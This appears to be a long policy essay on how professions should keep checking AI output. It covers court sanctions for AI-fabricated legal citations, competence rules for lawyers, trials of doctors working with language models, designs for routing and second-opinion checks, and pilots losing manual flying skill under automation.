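Ritchie (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, rejected the barrister's explanation that she had copied a case from her own list of authorities. He ordered her and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and required referrals to their regulators. He could not determine whether she had used AI.

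Two more senior judges then considered her conduct alongside that of a solicitor in another case, in a judgment the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published in June 2025. The solicitor's client, Hamad Al-Haroun, was suing a bank for £89.4 million and had done his own legal research, partly with public AI tools. The solicitor submitted this research to the court without checking it. Of the 45 citations the court examined, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. Many of the real cases did not support the point they were cited for.

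The court found that the solicitor had not known the truth, because someone trying to deceive that judge would be unlikely to invent one of her own decisions. It referred him to the SRA. The barrister denied using AI, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The judges thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. But they decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was extremely junior and there were questions about her supervision, which her chambers disputed. They referred her to the Bar Standards Board, and referred the law centre's solicitor to the SRA for his weak response to the council's letters.

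The judges based this on existing duties. They held that a lawyer who relies on AI research has the same responsibility as one who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search. They also listed what courts can do when a lawyer fails in that responsibility, from public criticism and costs orders to referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police, and said that public criticism alone would seldom be enough.

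Contempt can bring two years in prison, but negligence does not amount to contempt. To be in contempt, a lawyer must know that the material is false, or at least not honestly believe that it is true. Courts therefore cannot impose the most severe penalties on a lawyer who sincerely trusted the machine, even though that lawyer's checking most needs to improve.

The judgment also contains the best argument against relying on the duty alone. The barristers' and solicitors' professional bodies had warned about invented cases since 2023. The judges reviewed their guidance and concluded that issuing it "on its own is insufficient". They called on heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators to take practical measures so that every lawyer understood and followed the rules, and warned that courts would ask whether they had done so. CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd* explains that a later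 High Court decision extended the threat of referral to any lawyer connected with fake material, whether or not the lawyer was paid or named.

### How many cases, and what they cost

The best count comes from the database kept by Charlotin, the French lawyer, which includes only documents in which a court discusses AI use more than in passing. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025. By 12 October 2026, Vaquill found 2,184, of which 1,492 were American.

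Most of the American entries concern people who represented themselves. Lawyers were involved in 587, and the yearly count rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine and a half months of 2026. In a sample of 114 American cases, Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, found that the lawyers came overwhelmingly from solo practices or small firms, where there may be no colleague to read a draft.

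England and Wales have fewer such cases. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism count of at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Some involve non-lawyers, such as a police officer who had Copilot write a victim's statement. In another, a $21 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had made up, more than a year after similar conduct led to the warnings in *Ayinde*.

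Outcomes vary widely among the 587 entries for American lawyers. Only 116 record a professional sanction, such as a suspension. Sums above $1 appear in 158 entries, with a median of $3,000, though some of these are the other side's legal fees.

| Case | What the lawyer did | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mata (2023) | Cited fake cases and misled the court about them | $5,000 | Vaquill |
| Crabill (2023) | Found the problem before the hearing, kept quiet and blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, 90 days of it served | Vaquill |
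| Couvrette (2025–26) | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they supported | $110,204 | Vaquill |
| Lnu (2026) | Did not disclose the AI use when correcting the filing | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court | Vaquill |
| Richburg | Admitted the mistake and expressed remorse | Courses on AI ethics, no fine | National Law Review |
| Jackson Hospital | Filed more fake citations after losing the first motion | Over $55,000 in fees, removal from the case | National Law Review |
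| Flycatcher (2026) | Repeated the error after warnings | Client lost the case, lawyer owes $38,878 | The National Law Review |

How honest lawyers are once an error is discovered explains much of the difference in penalties. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline penalty, which concealment, delay and blaming others can increase. This is a sensible way to treat lawyers who have been caught, but it means that part of the penalty is for the cover-up, and the failure to check may itself be punished lightly.

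### Whether sanctions have reduced the errors

Rising counts do not prove that sanctions have failed. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI, so the share containing fake cases could be falling while the total climbs. Opponents and judges also look harder for them than they did in 2023. The counts show only that sanctions have not stopped the problem.

Other evidence counts against them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that courts raised penalties because they found that lighter ones had not deterred people. The lawyers in the Flycatcher and Jackson Hospital cases filed further false citations after a court had noticed the first ones, so even a warning to a particular lawyer doesn't always work. The tools have not solved the problem either. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models,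 and UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research tools.

A rough calculation suggests why the deterrent may be weak. Suppose that one unchecked brief in ten contains an invented case, that courts notice half of these, and that each one they notice costs the lawyer $3,000. Skipping the check then costs an average of

0.10 × 0.50 × $3,000 = $150 per brief

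which may be less than the lawyer charges for an hour. The first two figures are guesses, and a ruined reputation costs far more than $3,000. But the check takes time on every brief, whereas the penalty is occasional, and a busy lawyer can easily talk himself into taking the risk.

Even this assumes that the lawyer weighs the risk of being caught. Al-Haroun's solicitor did not know that any of the cases were fake, so he did not weigh that risk. A larger fine would not have changed what he did unless he had first learned that AI tools invent authorities, which is what supporters of compulsory training propose to teach.

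### Errors that leave no trace

Fabricated citations are a nearly ideal test of a general duty of competence. Checking a citation takes little effort, everyone agrees on how to do it, and an opponent who runs the same search can prove that the lawyer did not check. If the duty works poorly here, it will probably work even less well for errors that are harder to prove.

LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors and classed 53% as invented cases and 20% as false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). A search can usually expose both kinds. Another 26% were descriptions of real cases that did not match what the court had decided, and a search for the citation would miss these.

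The true share of such errors in lawyers' work is probably higher. A judge who cannot find a cited case knows at once that something is wrong. A brief that omits the best argument, or reads a precedent slightly too generously, looks like ordinary weak advocacy and is unlikely to lead to an order about AI. Similarly, if a radiologist agrees with the software and misses a tumour, the patient may not find out for years, and even then may be unable to show that a competent reader would have seen it. The citation cases are therefore weak evidence of how well liability protects judgement, in law or elsewhere.

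### From counting hours to self-assessment

The SRA has already replaced compulsory training hours with a general duty for English solicitors. Until November 2016 it expected them to complete 16 hours of training a year. It then asked them instead to reflect on their practice, identify what they needed to learn, learn it, and declare each year that they had done so. Solicitors could therefore choose how much of their training to spend on AI based on how much they used it, and skip the subject if they never did.

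The SRA is reconsidering how far it can trust solicitors to maintain their own competence. In *Strengthening our continuing competence approach* (2026), published in May, it announced a consultation on requiring every solicitor to record how they review and address their learning needs. It also proposed compulsory annual discussions of ethics. Records would let the regulator see whether solicitors had considered their learning needs, but a solicitor who misjudged their own weaknesses would record the same misjudgement.

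The Council for Licensed Conveyancers (CLC), which regulates specialist property lawyers, has gone further. Solicitor News' *New CLC code introduces mandatory competence checks for legal professionals* (2026) describes its Ongoing Competence Code, whose first annual cycle began on 1 November 2026. Each lawyer must complete at least eight learning activities a year, of any length, and explain how the learning improved their work. At least four of the activities must include an assessment, such as a test after a training session or written feedback from a qualified colleague. The CLC can make particular topics compulsory in a given year, so it could add AI without writing a new rule. It has promised to focus on support in the first year and does not regard the scheme as requalification.

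### How much continuing education changes practice

Opponents of compulsory courses often argue that the courses achieve little, and the best evidence comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (Forsetlund et al., 2021) combined 215 studies of more than 28,000 health professionals. Compared with no intervention, educational meetings raised professionals' compliance with recommended practice by about 7 percentage points. Patient outcomes improved by about 3 percentage points in the studies that measured them. The reviewers had moderate confidence in both figures.

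If doctors followed a guideline half the time, a meeting might raise that to 57%. The gain is modest, but workshops are cheap, and it would be worth having across a whole profession. The figure is also an average over very different subjects. The 2009 edition of the review concluded that meetings alone were unlikely to change complex behaviour. That is discouraging for teaching radiologists when to distrust a machine, but less so for getting lawyers to look up their citations, which is a simpler task.

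The review does not settle the argument about compulsion, because its trials compared people offered education with people who were not, and most did not test a legal obligation to attend. People forced into a course may learn less than volunteers, or they may have the most to learn. There is no comparable body of trials on the general duty of competence, so its supporters cannot claim that relying on it would do better than 7 points.

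### When a practitioner cannot tell that skill has slipped

The main weakness of a general duty is that it relies on practitioners to notice their own decline. A lawyer who has let software find his authorities for five years may feel as competent as ever because his briefs haven't got worse. He has no reason to book a course, and discipline would come too late.

Self-assessment is a poor safeguard against this. In *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined 20 comparisons between doctors' self-ratings and an outside measure. In 13 of them there was little or no relationship, or an inverse one, and several studies found that the least skilled and the most confident doctors rated themselves least accurately. None of the studies concerned AI, but there is no obvious reason why software that hides people's mistakes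 would make them better at judging those mistakes.

Regulators are not well placed to notice either. When the Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators in England and Wales, proposed stronger rules on continuing competence, some respondents objected that there was no evidence of widespread incompetence. As Legal Futures' *Regulators must tackle “out-of-date” lawyers, LSB says* reports, the board answered that none of the regulators was regularly and comprehensively assessing competence, which partly explains the lack of evidence.

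Defenders of the general duty reply that it works before anything goes wrong, because other people have an interest in enforcing it. McArdle and Benz expect insurers to ask whether a firm trains its staff, approves its tools, checks their output and keeps a record, and insurers can ask this before any client has complained. Partners who may have to answer for a colleague's work also have a reason to read it. This is a fair reply for large firms, but a weaker one for the solo practitioners who appear so often in the citation cases.

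Defenders can also point out that a regulator could test people under the general duty without writing any rule about AI. The Legal Services Board's draft policy included observation, examinations and reaccreditation as options. Such testing would meet the objection, but only if it covered work done without the machine. A conveyancer could meet the assessed part of the CLC's requirement with four short quizzes taken straight after four webinars, and nobody would learn whether she could still find a title defect that her software had missed.

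## The case for moving the check from the practitioner to the system

Compulsory training and the general duty of competence both rely on the person who signs the work to notice the machine's mistakes. The alternative is to arrange the work so that something else catches the mistakes that person misses. For example, a second program that read the same deeds might find a title defect even if the conveyancer had lost the ability to find it.

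Few people would object to software that looks up every citation in a brief. It is harder to accept the proposal that practitioners should stop reviewing every output in tasks that require judgement, where their review adds little, and that a profession may let the corresponding skill fade.

### Why a human check may add little

People are bad at monitoring reliable machines, as Bainbridge argued and later experiments on complacency found. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which recruiters who had a high-quality AI system read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than those who had a deliberately imperfect one. It also cites Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can lend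 legitimacy to flawed systems.

A more accurate machine also leaves fewer errors for the practitioner to find, so finding each one takes longer. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 60% of errors. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the practitioner spends nearly three hours per error caught. If 0.1% are wrong, that rises to about 139 hours, and someone who checks 40 outputs a day will receive a wrong output about once every five weeks. Catching a missed cancer might justify 139 hours of checking, but catching a slip in a lease summary usually would not.

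Supporters add that professions have lost skills before without harm to the public. This claim needs the most scrutiny, because the case for preserving practitioners' ability to check machine output depends on whether it is true.

### The comparison with open surgery

In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, an American hospital group, recalls worrying about younger doctors who were training in robotic surgery and in laparoscopic surgery, which uses small cuts and a camera. He feared they would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

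The comparison holds where a new method replaces the old skill in an emergency. Open surgery was the fallback, and in Chehade's account it became less necessary because the newer methods improved. Similarly, a lawyer who can no longer find a case in printed law reports has lost little if a reliable database does the same job.

The surgical example fits the checking of AI output less well. A surgeon who works through a camera still operates, sees the bleeding and decides what to do, and so practises surgical judgement daily. A radiologist who routinely accepts the software's marks may stop exercising judgement on the images. The change in surgery also took years, during which some patients presumably still needed a surgeon who could open the abdomen. The evidence is one surgeon's recollection about "many" complications, not all of them, and it includes no count of outcomes. Chehade added that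 medicine has to work towards such solutions.

A profession can therefore let a skill lapse once something other than the practitioner reliably catches the errors that practitioners once caught with that skill. Whether any judgement task has reached that point depends on how well people and machines perform it, separately and together.

### People, machines and pairs

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use their normal references. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 percentage points was not statistically significant. The model alone had a median score of 92% and scored 16 percentage points higher than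 the physicians who had only conventional resources.

The comparison was less even than those figures suggest. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model, while more than a quarter of the physicians had used such a model at most once. The model's score came from three runs through six cases, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead was 2 to 30 points. Someone had also examined each patient and written up the findings beforehand, which is a large part of diagnosis.

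A better way of working with the model narrowed the gap. *From Tool to Teammate*, a preprint by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), used the same cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with the doctor's and comment on both. The 70 doctors averaged 85% if they saw the model's opinion first and 82% if they answered before seeing it and then revised. The average with conventional resources alone was 75%. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the doctors and model together, although a comparison with only 30 model answers could easily miss a modest difference.

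*Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* describes a similar pattern in five cases. The model alone scored 33.8 points, physicians with the model 33.6, and physicians alone 29.0.

The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of 1,955 results from 420 papers on people who work with generative AI. On average, human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and in those, pairs fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall shrank to 0.20 without the outlying experiments but remained statistically significant. The same researchers had found a shortfall of 0.23 in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI.

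This is a demanding comparison because the better solo performer is chosen after the results are in. When the two are close, chance will tend to favour whichever one is chosen. The experiments also differed widely, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small human audits. Even so, two largely separate sets of studies now point in the same direction.

Reviews that mainly compare human-AI pairs with unaided people report much more positive results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found positive results in 121 of 140 studies. A typical example is *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, where AI assistance raised adjusted diagnostic accuracy from about 62% to 75%. Such results show that AI helps doctors, but not whether a doctor using AI does better than the AI alone.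 Of the 67 diagnostic studies in Strong's review that compared doctors with and without AI, 36 also reported how the AI did alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined studies that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together, and found that the pairs did not consistently outperform the AI alone.

### Where pairs beat the machine alone

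Margondai and colleagues report that, in the 2024 meta-analysis, pairs of a person and an AI did better than the stronger partner working alone by 0.46 standard deviations when that partner was the person, but worse by 0.54 when it was the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the same analysis found losses in decision tasks but gains in creating content.

A study of written explanations about end-of-life care fits the second pattern. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of explanations written by physicians, by AI, and by physicians revising an AI draft. The revised drafts were rated highest by a wide margin. The physicians were improving a text, which is a different task from accepting or rejecting a yes-or-no answer.

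*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses simple arithmetic to show when a practitioner and a machine can make better decisions together than either would alone. Suppose the practitioner never changes an answer that both reached. The pair's results can then differ from the machine's only when the practitioner overrules it. The pair beats the machine if more than half of those overrulings are right, which is another form of the break-even formula for a useful check. Likewise, the pair beats the practitioner if more than half of the practitioner's switches to the machine's answer are right.

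They tested this on seven clinical studies in which people answered first, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In a study of knee scans, radiologists kept their own answer over the AI's 440 times and were right 202 times (46%). They scored lower than the AI alone. Endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions on video overruled the AI 1,205 times and were right 79% of the time. They scored well above the AI alone.

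| Task | People | Machine | Both | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases, standard GPT-4 (medians) | 74% | 92% | 76% | Goh and colleagues |
| Same cases, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 87% | 82–85% | Everett and colleagues |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | Campagner and colleagues |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | Campagner and colleagues |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | Campagner and colleagues |
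| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | Campagner and colleagues |
| End-of-life explanations rated 4 or higher | 65% | 53% | 85% | *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* |

Human-AI pairs were more accurate than either partner alone in three of the seven studies. In those three, the people were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, while in the other four the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest a different explanation. In the four studies where the AI was more accurate, people who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer about 85% of the time or more. The pairs failed to beat the AI because people also rejected so many of its correct answers. All four of those studies used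 simulated AI systems, whereas two of the three successes used real ones, so the pattern may partly reflect how the experimenters built the simulations.

Experts may still outperform AI in many specialties. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 83 studies in which AI models matched non-expert physicians but trailed experts by 15.8 percentage points. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap, so any finding that practitioners and AI do better together needs to be retested whenever the model changes.

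### Designs that depend less on vigilance

One option is to give the same scan or contract to a second model, preferably from another developer, without giving it the first model's answer. Software then compares the two answers and sends any disagreement to a person.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 5% wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 95 cases and are both wrong in two or three. A person then reviews 95 cases instead of 1,000. But if the models share half their errors, they disagree in 50 cases and are both wrong in 25. A manager would see fewer disagreements and might conclude that the system was working better, even though about ten times as many errors were getting through.

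A model's second opinion can easily lose its independence if the model has the practitioner's answer. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case before it considered the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases where the model had those answers, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where it did not have them. A designer who wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the first opinion from the model, because an instruction to ignore it may not work.

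A less demanding option is for the system to attach a confidence score to each answer, so that the practitioner can concentrate on answers with low scores. This works only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. Researchers measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment with several AI systems that were all 66% accurate but differed on this measure. When the signal was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, people were more likely to outperform both their own first answers and the AI. A rise of 0.1 in the measure was associated with about 2 percentage points of extra gain.

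Language models' stated confidence is a poor source for such a signal. Margondai and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models' stated confidence was 80% to 100% whether or not their answers were right. How a system presents its confidence or reasons also matters. Of the 53 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that examined explanations or uncertainty, 38 reported benefits, but 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much.

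Practitioners can also follow Sánchez's advice to form a view before consulting the system, and record it so that they have to explain any later change. The evidence that forming a view first improves accuracy is weak. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the order made no significant difference to the overall score, but doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, which would explain some of the cases in the knee study where the AI was wrongly overruled.

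The sequence also leaves a record of the practitioner's answer, the machine's answer and the final decision. Once the correct answers are known, a hospital can use this record to count how often its radiologists were right when they overruled the software.

Routing changes the practitioner's work most. The system sorts cases by how doubtful they are, decides the clear ones itself and passes the rest to a person. Someone also checks a random sample of the clear ones. Suppose the machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 35 of them fall among the 200 most doubtful. If a practitioner decides those 200 and gets 10% wrong, total errors fall from 50 to 35, but at 20% they rise to 55. Routing therefore reduces errors only when practitioners make fewer mistakes than the machine on the doubtful cases.

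It may also reduce complacency. In this example, the machine would be wrong in more than one in six of the cases that reach the practitioner, instead of one in 20, so the practitioner would have more reason to stay alert. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, although they warn that this comparison does not establish the cause.

### A traffic light from three other models

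A trial from June 2026 combined a second opinion with a confidence signal. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) report it in a preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial followed an earlier one that tested whether wrong advice misleads doctors trained in AI. The 72 physicians in the new trial had also trained in AI, for at least ten hours according to the eligibility rules on ClinicalTrialsFinder.

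Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations, and a red, amber or green traffic-light rating for each case, averaged from three language models of different families. Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

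Qazi and colleagues found that the group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be substantial or barely noticeable. Because the physicians received both cues together, the trial cannot show which one helped. The overall score combines cases with and without planted errors, so it does not show whether physicians caught more errors, accepted more correct advice, or both.

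A useful product would make errors in far fewer than half of all cases. In ordinary work, a green light would nearly always be right, so physicians might stop looking at the cases marked green. The trial supports using other models to direct a practitioner's attention. It did not test removing the practitioner, because it had no group in which the four models decided alone.

### Shared errors, outages and unusual cases

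Critics point out that models from different companies may learn from much the same text and images, and so make the same mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own work, where an Anthropic model audited the output of OpenAI's models. The auditor agreed with 90% of the screening decisions, but agreement between two models does not prove that either is right. Supporters can reply that people share errors too, because they attend the same schools and read the same textbooks. Designers can also measure the overlap by giving both models cases with known answers and counting the errors they share.

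Outages are a more practical worry. Tanner reports that Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told the same *Newsweek* event, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." A second supplier helps, unless both systems run in the same data centre. The skill can also lapse more safely in work that can wait until the system returns, such as a surveyor's valuation. A hospital cannot postpone an emergency scan, and a few specialists who have kept their skills could not do the work of a whole department.

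Unusual cases provide the best argument for keeping people involved. Campagner and colleagues use the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" for cases in which a person correctly sees that a formula is wrong. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Such cases were common in the knee study, where the radiologists' first answer was right and the AI's was wrong 223 times. A system that always followed the AI would have lost all of those correct answers.

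Supporters would send unusual cases to a person and automate the rest, but the machine has to recognise which cases are unusual. Its confidence score may be high because it has no information about the broken leg, and a second model with the same information may give the same answer. A designer can add rules, such as sending every patient with an implant or a rare condition to a specialist, but only for exceptions that somebody has thought of. Reviewing large random samples of automated cases could reveal others.

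### Who answers for harm

When a practitioner signs every output, an injured client or patient knows whom to blame. If software decides the clear cases, responsibility spreads even more widely than Sánchez described, and may reach whoever chose the threshold for routing cases. Strong and colleagues found that studies of AI in healthcare often discuss accountability and patient safety but rarely test arrangements for them.

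A signature does not make the work safer if the person who signs has no realistic chance of finding the error. It gives the client someone to sue, and it may unfairly punish a practitioner for the employer's choice. Supporters of system checks would instead hold a named person responsible for what they can control, such as which system the firm uses, which cases it automates and whether anyone measures the system's errors. RICS's sampling rule for bulk outputs already works in much the same way.

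This would require changing the rules for many professions. Under *Ayinde*, for example, lawyers have a duty to check their research, and a law firm could not meet that duty by buying a second model. Margondai and colleagues suggest that regulators set measurable standards for the person and machine together, such as the share of planted errors they detect. A regulator could then approve a system with less human review if it met the standard, and require more review otherwise.

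### The comparison that would settle it

A decisive trial would randomly assign real cases to three arrangements: a practitioner reviews every output, the machine decides alone, or the machine decides the clear cases and a second model helps send the doubtful ones to a practitioner. A fourth arrangement, in which practitioners work unaided, would show what the machine contributes. The trial would need to use current systems at their normal error rate, because people behave differently when half the answers are wrong.

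The trial would have to count the machine errors people missed separately from the correct outputs they made wrong, and weigh both by the harm they did. It would also need enough unusual cases to show whether human checking improves results in them. An hour-long session of written cases cannot provide this. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 0.7%, researchers would need about 15,000 cases in each group. The MASAI trial of breast screening shows that researchers can run medical trials of that size.

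If full review prevented no more harm than routing, the case for making practitioners check every output would be weak for that task. If it prevented more, the profession would have to keep its practitioners able to do it. The trial would also have to run for several years, with periods when the AI was switched off, because the practitioners reviewing doubtful cases in the first month would have learned their skills before the system arrived.

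## The case for practising and testing unaided skill: the airline record

A profession can also require practitioners to do some of their work without the machine, and test how well they do it. Airlines are the main precedent. Automation flies an airliner for most of a journey, but the pilots must be able to take over at any moment, and they have to prove this in a simulator throughout their careers.

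Practising and testing unaided skill avoids some weaknesses of the other approaches. A course on AI's limits goes out of date when the software changes, but a surveyor who can value a house unaided can question any valuation tool. Testing practitioners with the machine off also shows what they can do alone, which good results with the machine on may hide, and it doesn't rely on them to notice their own decline.

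Practising without the machine takes up the time it would have saved. If a tool cuts a four-hour job to two hours, doing one job in twenty without it adds an average of six minutes per job. That is little time to spend if it preserves a skill the practitioner needs, but it is wasted if the practice is too rare to help.

### Two crashes

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The Airbus A330 climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. French investigators concluded that neither co-pilot mentioned the warning and that the crew never understood they had stalled, so they never made the standard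 recovery, which begins with lowering the nose. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013, in clear weather, and three passengers died. The pilot flying the Boeing 777 had unintentionally left the automatic throttle in a mode that did not control speed. The plane's speed fell more than 30 knots below target, and the crew tried to abandon the landing too late. The US National Transportation Safety Board determined that the crew had not properly understood the automation or monitored their airspeed, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016).

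The Air France pilots had to take over after the automation had visibly disconnected, but the Asiana pilots had to notice for themselves that theirs was not doing what they assumed, which is closer to the problem of checking AI output. In 1994 the Safety Board had already found similar monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents it reviewed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, issued a safety alert in January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash. The alert encouraged airlines to promote hand flying in training and on passenger flights. Expert groups had warned that pilots relied too much on automation and might not be ready for non-routine situations. The FAA issued another alert, on proficiency in manual flight, in 2017. Airlines were not required to follow either alert.

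### What pilots keep and what they lose

In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots fly regularly but spend much of their time supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether this was enough to preserve the skills needed to fly manually. The study, led from NASA, put 16 working airline pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. A second pilot sat beside each of them and carried out routine tasks on request, but gave no advice.

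The researchers first tested hand control. In the hardest version, the pilots flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised this way. During the arrival, they left the assigned course once in 48 assignments. They strayed by more than 10 knots from 15% of assigned speeds and by more than 300 feet from 10% of assigned altitudes. With the autopilot on, they strayed that far from 8% of speeds and 2% of altitudes, and nobody left the course.

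These differences were not statistically significant, although a test of 16 pilots could easily miss a moderate one. Pilots did worse in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, where they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

Casner and colleagues then took away the computer that handles navigation. The pilots had to find their way with radio beacons, which they had all learned to do early in their training and none still practised. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, and all but one reached it, so they could still work the equipment. They had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing. Six then failed to fly the published heading, and three had descended below the minimum altitude for the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant mistake.

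Casner told Inside Science that the more worrying problems appeared in building and updating a mental picture of the flight, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

Finally, the researchers made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally alert the crew.

| What failed | Said that something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Strayed off altitude or heading, or approached a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
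|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Pilot's heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault and would have scored almost full marks on a test of detection alone, but many then responded poorly. Five pilots did not compare the faulty altimeter with the working ones in the same cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. The airspeed failure resembled the one on Air France 447. All but one pilot followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power.

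About every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, an experimenter also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% by hand without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their thinking skills depends on how closely they follow the flight while the automation flies.

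That would help anyone who wants to preserve skill without switching the machine off. But the link may exist only because weaker pilots both daydream more and fly worse. With only 16 pilots, the measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.1 and 0.8. The researchers also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew less automated aircraft, so they inferred the decline from what the pilots could do in the simulator.

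*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument approach and concluded that automation also erodes fine-motor flying skill. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, and they too saw some rustiness.

One result seems to count against practice. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others in any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers only a few familiar faults. A 2013 NASA study similarly found that what pilots learn from scripted emergencies in airline training may not carry over to real flights. Practice may therefore need to be unpredictable to be useful.

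### What the auditors found

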